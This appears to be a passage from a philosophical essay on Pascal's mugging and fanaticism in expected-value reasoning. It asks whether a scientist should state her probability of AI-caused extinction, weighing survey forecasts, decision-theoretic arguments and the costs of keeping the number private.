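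The drawback is that catastrophes of very different sizes count as almost equally bad. On this formula, losing 10^16 lives is only about 1 percent worse than losing 10^13, although a thousand times as many people die. The scientist would therefore rather face a 98 percent chance of losing 10^16 lives than lose 10^13 for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, partly because such a limit leads to this kind of extreme risk-seeking. They also doubt that a further year of suffering matters less because many years of it came before.

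A limit on how good an outcome can be leads to extreme caution instead of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone for whom 10 billion extra years of happy life is very close to the limit. She has to choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The additional happy years add almost nothing for her, so she may choose the first bet to avoid an extra second of misery.

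The result also depends heavily on what the limit applies to. In the table, the limit applies to the size of a loss, measured from the way things are now. Suppose the scientist uses the same formula to limit the total value of all future lives instead. If there will be 10^16 of them, the total is already so close to the limit that losing 8 million makes almost no difference, whereas extinction still removes everything. The break-even probability for the precaution is then about 8 in 10^15, which is 100,000 times lower than with no limit. This kind of limit would stop a mugger who promises endless happiness, but it would strengthen the interviewer's argument.

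Beckstead and Thomas show that such a limit can also favour odd long shots. They imagine a utopia whose recorded history is almost entirely happy, but whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a miserable past. They compare a policy that would modestly benefit everyone alive with one that would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was as happy as recorded, the world is already near the limit and benefits to everyone alive add very little value, so the limit may favour the second policy.

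Beckstead and Thomas conclude that caution about risk, as described in the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, avoids fanaticism only if value also has a limit. In her theory, people replace each probability with a weight that reflects their attitude to risk. If that weight is above zero, a large enough payoff will make up for it, however small it is. In the case of AI, a risk-averse person would also give the worst outcomes more weight, which helps the interviewer.

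### Marking down estimates that have little evidence behind them

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different kind of reply in his 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He suggested combining an estimate of how much good an action would do with prior beliefs about similar actions, and giving the estimate less weight the less reliable it is.

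The standard model of this uses two bell curves. Before seeing the estimate, a person thinks that the true value t of the action is probably near m, give or take a spread of s. The estimate x equals the true value plus a random error, which has a typical size of e. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible t after she has seen the estimate is proportional to

exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − t)²/2e²).

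The product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak. The peak is where the exponent stops rising, which is where (m − t)/s² + (x − t)/e² = 0. Solving for t gives the adjusted estimate:

t = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of the prior belief and the new estimate, each weighted by its precision (one divided by the square of its spread).

To apply this to the example precaution, let one unit be 8 million lives, the number lost by taking the precaution. The interviewer multiplies a probability of 8 in 10 million by 10^16 future lives and gets 8 billion lives saved, or 1,000 units. Suppose his estimate could easily be wrong by 1,000 units, and that the scientist previously thought measures like this save about zero lives, give or take one unit. The adjusted estimate is (0 + 1,000/1,000²) / (1 + 1/1,000²), or about 0.001 units. That is about 8,000 lives saved, far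 fewer than the 8 million lost.

| Estimate | Adjusted, if the error is as large as the estimate | Adjusted, if the error is always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 500,000 |

If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, the mugger lowers the adjusted value of his offer by promising more, but if the error stays small, promising more still raises it.

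This changes the estimate but not the rule. The scientist still picks the option with the highest expected value, so she would have to accept a fanatical gamble if the evidence for it were good enough. That may be an advantage, because it could explain why handing over the wallet makes more sense in the snow case, where weather records support the small probability, than in the mugger case.

The result depends heavily on the bell curve she starts with. If its average is zero and its spread is one unit, it implies a probability of less than 1 in 10^217,000 that any measure of this kind would save 1,000 units. It is hard to see how anyone could be so sure of that, and Duncan's objection that the skeptical agnostic's starting point is dogmatic seems to apply here too. A starting curve with thicker tails, which allows for a few enormously valuable measures, would shrink the estimate much less.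 She also has to say what counts as a measure of this kind, which for AI is the reference-class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raise against the forecasters.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that these replies have a problem that changing their details would not fix. They imagine someone on her deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1 percent less likely to work.

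Every trade looks excellent. After about 20,700 trades, her chance of getting anything has fallen to one in a billion. After 50,000, her ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

She can judge this sequence in only three ways. She can refuse one of the trades, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. She can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which they call recklessness and is nearly the same as fanaticism. Or she can give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Someone who ignores small probabilities or puts an upper limit on value is timid, and will at some point refuse a trade that looks as good as the others.

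Beckstead and Thomas use an imagined machine to challenge the view that, once a prize is enormous enough, we should not accept even a slight extra risk of losing it for a larger one. The machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. An upgrade would let it save 10,000 if it works properly, but would introduce a 1 percent failure rate, and when it fails it would save only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such upgrades, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and saves nobody when it fails. A timid theory might imply that this machine is no better than the original, even though every upgrade was an obvious improvement.

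Fanaticism has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible results. Whatever she wins, she would give it up to play again. If infinite payoffs are possible, she will also prefer any chance of one, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are nearly certain, and right, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. If these people are fanatics, they will probably spend almost everything they have looking for one, when they could have built a utopia.

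### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept the fanatical conclusion. He begins with a choice between donating to save one person from malaria for certain and donating to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. He admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust it. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another study, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

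That is good evidence that people reason badly about small probabilities. But it supports fanaticism less than Wilkinson suggests, because a person who has learned to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million could still reject the conclusion.

Wilkinson's stronger argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept at least one of two unwelcome results. It seems that if one option is better than another, it should still be better when we multiply all the values by the same amount. The first result is that this principle fails, as it does when we limit the badness of losses. On the formula above, losing 1,000 lives for certain is better than a 98 percent chance of losing a million, but multiplying both losses by 10 billion reverses the preference, as we saw with 10^13 and 10^16 lives. Someone who ignores small probabilities can keep the principle, but then the second result follows, that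 an arbitrarily slight difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value.

Wilkinson thinks his last argument is the most damaging. Suppose a person thinks a risky option is no better than a safe one. She is also very unsure how much good or bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can change. If she cares about total value and her uncertainty has the right shape, with a fair chance of extremely good and extremely bad histories, then the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to bring the total up to any given level, and more likely to reach some levels. The risky option is therefore better by stochastic dominance, a principle few people dispute. But if she learned exactly what had happened, she would go back to thinking the risky option no better, whatever she learned. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational.

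This argument relies on the principle that if one option wouldn't be better than another no matter what we learned, it isn't better now. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so nobody can consistently use both to support it.

Russell finds a similar problem with an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, who say that timid theories make our choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies. This complaint rests on the principle that we can ignore anything that is the same whichever option we choose. Russell tests the principle with lotteries for creating happy lives. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and lottery W creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same chances of creating one life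 fewer in each case: 1, 3, 7 and so on, so W is clearly better than either.

But we can link the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the chances they should have, and together they always create twice as many lives as W. So X here and Y in a distant galaxy create the same total number of lives as two copies of W, even though W is better than either X or Y. If only the number of lives matters, we can't always ignore what happens far away.

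Weaker versions of both principles avoid these contradictions and, with some further assumptions, support fanaticism. Russell doubts that these versions deserve the same trust, given that the general ones fail. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he concludes that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles (one is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is), but that establishing even a weak form of fanaticism requires considerably stronger assumptions. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in *Ethics*, the journal that had published Wilkinson's defence.

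Someone who leans against fanaticism may also have to allow for being wrong. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that she has some confidence in several theories of value, uses expected utility to handle her uncertainty about them, and agrees with the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own scale of value is a weighted sum of theirs. If one of their scales has no limit, neither does the sum, so even slight confidence in a fanatical theory makes her a fanatic. She can avoid this by following the theory she finds most credible, but that means treating uncertainty about value differently from uncertainty about facts.

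### What silence leaves in place

If the scientist only declines to give her number, she hasn't made any of these changes. She has withheld one input to the calculation and kept the rule. If she still chooses by expected value, she is as exposed as before to every other argument of this kind, including some in which nobody asks her anything. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a random stranger in a stadium, who has some minute chance of rewarding her beyond measure if she hands over her wallet. The stranger might also punish her for it, which complicates the calculation, but nothing guarantees that the two chances cancel out.

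The interviewer can also make his argument without her number. He might say, "You won't give me a number, but surely the chance is at least one in a billion." With 10^16 lives at stake, refusing the precaution would then lose at least 10 million lives in expectation, more than the 8 million that would be lost by taking it. She could reply that the chance is lower than that, but then she has given him an upper bound. She could say that she can't compare the chance even with one in a billion, but then she is relying on the probability gap again. Or she could say that multiplying isn't the way to decide, but she could have said that after giving him a number.

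The table compares someone who refuses to state a probability with people who state one. The probability threshold is 1 in 100,000, and the limit on losses is 100 billion lives, with a similar limit on gains.

| How she decides | Precaution at "one in a million", 10^16 lives | Precaution at "10 percent", 8 billion lives | Wallet for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, number stated | Take it | Take it | Hand it over, unless the chances cancel |
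| Ignores tails below the threshold | Refuse it, if extinction from all causes together is below the threshold | Take it | Keep it |
| Limits gains and losses | Refuse it | Take it | Keep it |
| Marks down weak estimates | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Keep it |
| Expected value, number not stated | Take it | Take it | Hand it over, unless the chances cancel |

The first and last rows are the same because her own credence determines what she should do, whether or not she tells anyone. At 10 percent, neither the threshold nor the limit gives her a reason to refuse the precaution. If her private number is that high, she doesn't need a theory of tiny probabilities, and silence would hide that the interviewer's case is an ordinary one.

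Silence is easier to defend as a stopgap that gives the scientist time to think. She may be confident that the fanatical conclusion is wrong but, having read this literature, still not know which principle to give up. That is a respectable position, because people are often right to reject an argument's conclusion before they can say which premise is false, and Russell thinks it would be premature to be confident in any of the consistent views. If she names a number, the interviewer may press her to accept its consequences or to produce a complete theory of choice on the spot, and she doesn't have one.

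But silence works as a stopgap only if she has already stopped letting expected value settle decisions when the probabilities are tiny. Her doubt about that rule then protects her from the argument, and she can state it directly. She could say that she puts the chance at about one in a million, that she doesn't think such a chance becomes decisive if the population at stake is large enough, and that she hasn't chosen a rule to replace expected value. The interviewer may find that unsatisfying, but he would have just as much trouble producing a rule without strange consequences.

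## Whether the case for AI precautions depends on tiny probabilities

The scientist needs an answer to fanaticism only if the interviewer's case depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and often it doesn't.

People who call the case for AI precautions "Pascalian" may be thinking of the probability that AI causes extinction, the probability that a given action prevents it, or the probability that humanity would otherwise have a vast future. Any one of these could be tiny when the others aren't, so it helps to see where each enters the calculation. Suppose an action lowers the probability of extinction by d. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, there is a probability q that another F people will live. In expectation, the action saves

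d × (8 billion + q × F)

lives. The probability of extinction itself, p, doesn't appear in the formula, but d can't be larger than p. If d × 8 billion is already more than the action costs, the interviewer can leave q and F out, and his argument doesn't need astronomical stakes.

### Estimates of the probability of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to its announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants tried to persuade one another and could earn money by succeeding. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, the organisers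 rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the following figures for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that waiting won't settle the disagreement either. The experts' median forecast gives humanity a 97 percent chance of surviving and the superforecasters' gives it 99.62 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

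Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust either group's forecasts, but they would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose. However, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Longterm Wiki, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. That is some reason not to dismiss the experts' higher figure, though skill at predicting AI progress in mathematics may not carry over to predicting extinction.

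*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey with a slightly different question. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and a 10 percent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The panel was not generally pessimistic about AI. When the institute surveyed it a few weeks earlier for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

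Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,321 of them about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand and got a mean of 50.5 percent, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

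Some current and former employees of AI companies also give high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several, including Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, who puts extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who says about 50 percent without giving a date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question, but the models learned from what people had already written, so their answers add little evidence.

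The probability depends heavily on how the event is defined. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, the respondents gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

The newer numbers are no better founded than the tournament's, and Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions. But most of the probabilities people give for extinction are between a few tenths of a percent and 50 percent, far above the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal assigns to the mugger's claim in Bostrom's story. The exception is the lowest quarter of superforecasters, whose answers are indistinguishable from zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's graph. An argument from AI extinction might well look Pascalian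 to those forecasters.

### Counting only the people alive now

We can ignore future generations and multiply these probabilities by 8 billion. The table also shows whether the example precaution, which loses 8 million lives, would be worth taking.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | If the precaution removes the whole risk | If it removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (median AI expert) | 240 million | Take it | Take it |
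| 1% (upper-quartile superforecaster) | 80 million | Take it | Breaks even |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 30 million | Take it | Refuse it |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Refuse it | Refuse it |
| One in a million | 8,000 | Refuse it | Refuse it |

The calculation assumes that extinction would kill today's population of 8 billion. If extinction came in the 2090s, most people alive now would already have died of other causes, and most of the victims would be people who haven't been born yet. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore use a smaller figure if she expects extinction to come late. The 8 billion figure is still suitable for someone who cares about whoever is alive at the time, unless the population shrinks.

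At the superforecasters' median estimate, the scientist should take the precaution if it eliminates the risk and refuse it if it removes only a tenth of the risk. Her choice therefore depends on how well the precaution works. People could disagree about that, as they could about a flood barrier, and they wouldn't need a theory of infinite or astronomical value to settle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone asking why it matters whether policymakers believe the risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, when both sound low. With 8 billion lives at stake, the difference is about 79 million expected deaths. They concede that even a 1 percent risk would have drastic implications for policy, and they say that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority for society. Their case against drastic policies therefore depends on the estimates being unfounded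 rather than tiny.

### Small probabilities that people already act on

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, by the blogger Ozy Brennan, argues that 1 percent and 10 percent are ordinary probabilities. If a friend says the library gives out free ice cream one day a week but can't remember which day, nobody would call it Pascalian to walk over and check. About 1 percent of Americans are in prison or jail, and about 1 percent of people have red hair. Brennan's own estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years, if forced to give one at gunpoint, is "maybe 1%".

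Brennan agrees that Pascalian reasoning is a mistake at tiny probabilities. Someone who claims a 1 in 10^21 chance of improving the long-term future can't rule out that the chance is ten times smaller, or that some equally unlikely side effect makes things worse. The more speculative a plan is, the more likely it is to look good only because someone has made an error in its favour. But Brennan is just as critical of people who use the problems with Pascalian reasoning to dismiss all work on existential risk, since the people Brennan interviewed in AI safety never gave such tiny probabilities.

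These examples show that people can reason sensibly about a 1 percent chance, but not that the chance of AI extinction is 1 percent. We can count how many people have red hair, while Brennan's 1 percent is a guess that gives some weight to the fears of people who build AI. Brennan also goes too far in saying that we should go ahead freely only with technologies that we know for certain won't cause extinction. If certainty means a probability of exactly zero, few technologies would qualify, and Brennan's rule would amount to Muratori's view that any chance at all is too much.

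People often take precautions against risks much smaller than 1 percent. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill observe that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Airline pilots regularly practise what to do if an engine fails, although engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance that one hits Earth this century is probably below one in a million.

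A probability of one in a million doesn't by itself make a precaution such as wearing a seat belt foolish. But wearing one takes almost no effort, and we know from accident records how much it helps. At one in a million, AI extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a research programme of reasonable size but not a precaution that results in 8 million deaths.

### The chance that an action makes a difference

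A high probability of extinction doesn't imply that anyone can do much about it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is only a tiny chance that he can, but he reminds you that the fate of an enormous number of people depends on it. When you say that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 percent. It is still Pascal's mugging, because his argument relies on the tiny chance that giving him your wallet would change the outcome.

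That isn't convincing, because what matters is the probability that handing over the wallet changes the result, which is d in the formula above. A reader of Brennan's essay who works in AI safety similarly argues that even if the risk of extinction isn't tiny, the influence a typical person's career has on it may be. So someone can consistently have a P(doom) of 50 percent and still think that leaving their career to work on AI safety would be giving in to a mugger.

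In the comments on Thornley's post, one reader says that people who cite a high P(doom) are usually discussing what a government or society should do. Thornley agrees that this makes a difference. If extinction is likely, it is safe to assume that the United States government has a fair chance of preventing it, but the same assumption about one person is so doubtful that it should be stated. The example precaution is a public policy, so in that case d could be a large part of p.

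Another reader argues that the objection can fail for individuals too, because small contributions add up. If a huge number of people each hand over a wallet, and together they are sure to save everyone, it would be absurd for each of them to refuse because one wallet makes almost no difference. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each lowers it by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If they all followed a rule of ignoring chances smaller than 1 in 100,000, which Thorstad attributes to Condorcet, each would ignore their own share, and the whole percentage point would be lost. But the average can mislead someone deciding whether to join them, since an extra person may add much less than those who started earlier.

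Voting has the same structure. Suppose a referendum is held on the example precaution, which would remove the whole risk, and the scientist has a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote. If the probability of extinction is 0.38 percent, the precaution saves a net 22 million lives in expectation, and her vote for it saves about two. Few people would say she is being mugged if she votes for that reason, even though her chance of making a difference is tiny. She can roughly estimate that chance from the size of the electorate, whereas in the stranger's case she has only his word.

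Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to matter, because everyone is at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because people who want AI companies to move faster are just as close to these leaders, and the scientist can't tell from the number of introductions whether anyone would listen. She also has to subtract the chance that her efforts make extinction more likely, as with the treaty that moves AI development to less careful companies.

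She can't learn any of this from P(doom). To estimate d, she needs to know how likely extinction is with the action and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closer to this than most surveys, because its members gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if AI progresses rapidly and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. The panel defined a catastrophe as killing at least 800 million people, so an action that removed all eight percentage points of risk would save at least 64 million lives in expectation. But a world in which AI progresses slowly because the technical problems are hard may be safer for reasons that wouldn't apply if governments slowed it down, and we can't tell from the panel's answers how much of the difference a law would capture.

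One reader of Thornley's post thinks the mugger story fits investment in AI better than precautions against it. In the reader's joke version, a stranger stops the chief executive of Microsoft in an alley, asks for $140 billion, and promises to create God and make him God's boss. If the scientist won't let a small chance of losing an enormous future decide the matter, she has to apply the same rule to a small chance of gaining one when she estimates the benefits of AI that a precaution would give up.

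### The chance of a vast future

Critics of longtermism often have the size of the future in mind. They may accept a 10 percent chance of AI extinction and still call the argument Pascalian, because its conclusion depends on a small probability that humanity would otherwise spread across the galaxy and number 10^40 or more. Replying that P(doom) is high only strengthens their objection. If the risk of extinction stays at 10 percent in every century, humanity lasts nine more centuries on average. With 10 billion births in each, that makes 90 billion future lives, which is eleven times the number of people alive now but far fewer than 10^40.

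The future will be vast only if existential risk falls, and the claim that it will fall is called the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad breaks the ambitious versions of this hypothesis into separate claims: the risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century; it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries; and it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years without exception. He thinks it is far from obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 1 in 10^15.

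Thorstad argues that a claim doesn't deserve a nontrivial probability just because nobody can rule it out. Nobody can rule out his invented "time of carols" hypothesis, on which someone ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. We could invent a hypothesis about an equally good future to cancel it, and someone else could then invent another bad one, but Thorstad thinks the only sensible reply is that the carols hypothesis is wildly implausible. He wants longtermists to argue for their claims in the same way, by comparing how plausible they are.

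In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Yetter-Chappell had already applied his point about a 1 percent chance of high stakes to rival models of how the future might go. He thinks Thorstad overlooked this point when concluding in earlier work that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". A hypothesis can be probably false and still determine the expected value, unless an equally credible hypothesis with opposite implications cancels it out.

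This doesn't commit him to paying muggers. In a footnote, he says that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one, which is how he dismisses Pascal's mugger. He finds the time of perils much more credible than the mugger's story or the time of carols. So he and Thorstad agree that some claims deserve almost no credence, but disagree about whether the time of perils is one of them.

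A reader of Yetter-Chappell's post argued that Yetter-Chappell's side must be overconfident too, because the future can be vast only if the risk of extinction becomes extremely small. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and halves every century after that, it reaches about 1 in 10^18 by the 100th, and the reader doubted that anyone could be so sure of humanity's safety. The reader later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall much more slowly. Suppose that, from the second century on, a humanity that has lasted until the Nth century has a 1/N risk of extinction in that century. The chance of surviving N centuries is then about 1/N, and the chance of dying out in the Nth is about 1/N². If a future of N centuries has a value of N, the possibility of dying out in the Nth adds N × 1/N² = 1/N to the expected value. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit,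 so the expected value of the future is infinite.

The reader gave in a little too quickly. The sum grows without limit, but very slowly. If Earth remains habitable for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, and people never leave it, the sum reaches only about 17, so humanity lasts 17 centuries on average. But with a somewhat lower risk of 1/(10N) in the Nth century, humanity lasts about 2 million centuries on average, even though the risk starts at 10 percent and is still 1 in 1,000 in the hundredth century. That pattern doesn't sound absurd, partly because every century that people survive is some evidence that the danger is lower than they feared. If the scientist gives this pattern a credence of just 1 percent, and a billion people live in each century, she should expect about 2 × 10^13 future lives, or 2,500 times the number alive now.

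Yetter-Chappell is therefore right that a long future on Earth deserves more than a vanishingly small probability. But this doesn't support the blogger who gave the estimate of 10^52 future people a 0.01 percent chance of being right. He also suggests that a 1 in a trillion chance of a system that doubles the number of minds with each extra unit of energy would make the expected number of future people far larger. Thorstad's complaint is entirely fair here, because the blogger offers no evidence for the 1 in a trillion figure and could have picked any other number.

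Thorstad also points out that longtermists can't keep asking for nontrivial probabilities without weakening their argument. They may ask for one that the risk will fall, another that population will grow, and another that choosing by expected value is correct even at long odds. If an argument needs five such assumptions, and each has a 1 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 1 in 10^10. Multiplied by that chance, 10^16 future lives count for only a million, far fewer than the 8 billion people already here.

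### When silence answers the argument

Suppose the interviewer says, "You can't rule out extinction, and 10^52 people might live if we avoid it." He has offered no evidence for any probability, and the scientist is right not to let him turn "can't rule it out" into a number of his choosing. Here he is actually making the kind of argument she stays silent to avoid. But she should challenge q, the probability of that enormous future. She could say that p is 5 percent and that he has given no reason to believe in the 10^52 people.

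Now suppose he says, "The median superforecaster puts extinction at 0.38 percent. This precaution would remove the whole risk, but it would lose 8 million lives." He hasn't mentioned future generations, and his probability is higher than many that engineers and insurers deal with every day. If she answers that she doesn't give numbers because of Pascal's mugging, she hasn't addressed his argument. She could instead object, perhaps with good reason, that the 0.38 percent has no basis, as Narayanan and Kapoor would, or that the precaution would work badly or lose more lives than he says.

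If he asks her to leave her job and work on AI safety, neither p nor q is likely to settle whether she should. She would have to consider what she could contribute that others wouldn't, and she might reasonably conclude that it is too little to justify the change, whether her P(doom) is 1 percent or 50 percent.

She can usually tell which kind of argument she is facing by leaving out everyone not yet born and checking whether the argument still works. If it does, she is being asked an ordinary question about costs and benefits, and she is avoiding it by staying silent. If it works only when the unborn are included, her suspicion may be justified, depending on how large a future the interviewer's argument requires and how likely that future is. But if she thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million, she would do better to say so, because he would then have to admit that his case for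 the precaution depends on people who may never exist.

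## Keeping a number private and the alternatives to silence

The scientist may have good reasons not to say "one in a million", even if saying so would help her against the interviewer. She may expect people to quote her number as a measurement, or to multiply it by 10^52 future lives. She can then coherently keep her credence to herself and still use it when she votes or chooses what to work on. Similarly, a manager may have a fair idea which of her staff will resign next, but she has no duty to tell anyone who asks.

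But the scientist has to be careful how she declines. When Nanda declined, he let listeners know he had an answer. If she says there is no number while privately using 5 percent to decide how to vote, she misleads people.

She could also mislead them with a true statement. One contributor to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* tells average people that the chance is "> 1%", and adds that a passenger plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing would not take off. Listeners tend to assume that a speaker gives the strongest bound she can, so many would conclude that the contributor's own figure is just above 1 percent. Yet the contributor would accept limiting everyone to computers with about half a megabyte of memory, as part of a programme to stop people creating dangerous AI by accident, which suggests a much higher figure.

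### What other people lose

Suppose the scientist's credence in AI extinction is 0.2 percent and a colleague's is 30 percent. Both say only that they take the risk seriously, and both support the example precaution, which breaks even at 0.1 percent counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Then someone proposes a measure that costs as much but removes only a hundredth of the risk, so it breaks even at 10 percent. The colleague votes for it and the scientist votes against it, and neither understands why they disagree.

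Nobody else can check her private number against her other estimates either. She might think there is an even chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, a one in five chance that people then lose control of it, and a one in ten chance that everyone dies if people lose control. Multiplied together, these give 1 percent, five times her 0.2 percent. One contributor to the online discussion mentions this kind of check as an obvious benefit of using numbers.

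Another contributor replies that a probability is only a summary of someone's thinking, like an average. Two people who each report an average of seven may have started from lists with no number in common, but they will wrongly believe they agree. This contributor keeps numbers out of posts because about half the comments would otherwise be about the number. These are good reasons not to give a number alone, but they don't count against giving it with the reasoning behind it.

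Silence also makes it harder to hold her to a forecast. In their research review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel point out that precise numbers let people check forecasts against outcomes and help forecasters improve. This matters less for extinction, because nobody could confirm a forecast that came true. She would avoid far more accountability by refusing to say how likely AI is to cause a major blackout in the next two years.

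### Words instead of numbers

Many people who won't give a number are willing to say "very unlikely". *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how readers understand such terms. The climate panel assigns numerical meanings to seven of them. The researchers showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only words, and about half of these could look up the official meanings in a table. The other volunteers saw a numerical range beside each term.

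| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range beside the words, people's median estimate for "very unlikely" was no lower than for "unlikely". Adding the ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the official meanings from 53 to 41 percent. Budescu and his colleagues call the problem an "illusion of communication", because people assume everyone else understands a term as they do.

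The wording of some sentences may also have confused people. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get enough negative terms, and one ended up saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have given a high number. But the answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same term, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, a later study of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries also found that readings were too close to 50 percent. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent.

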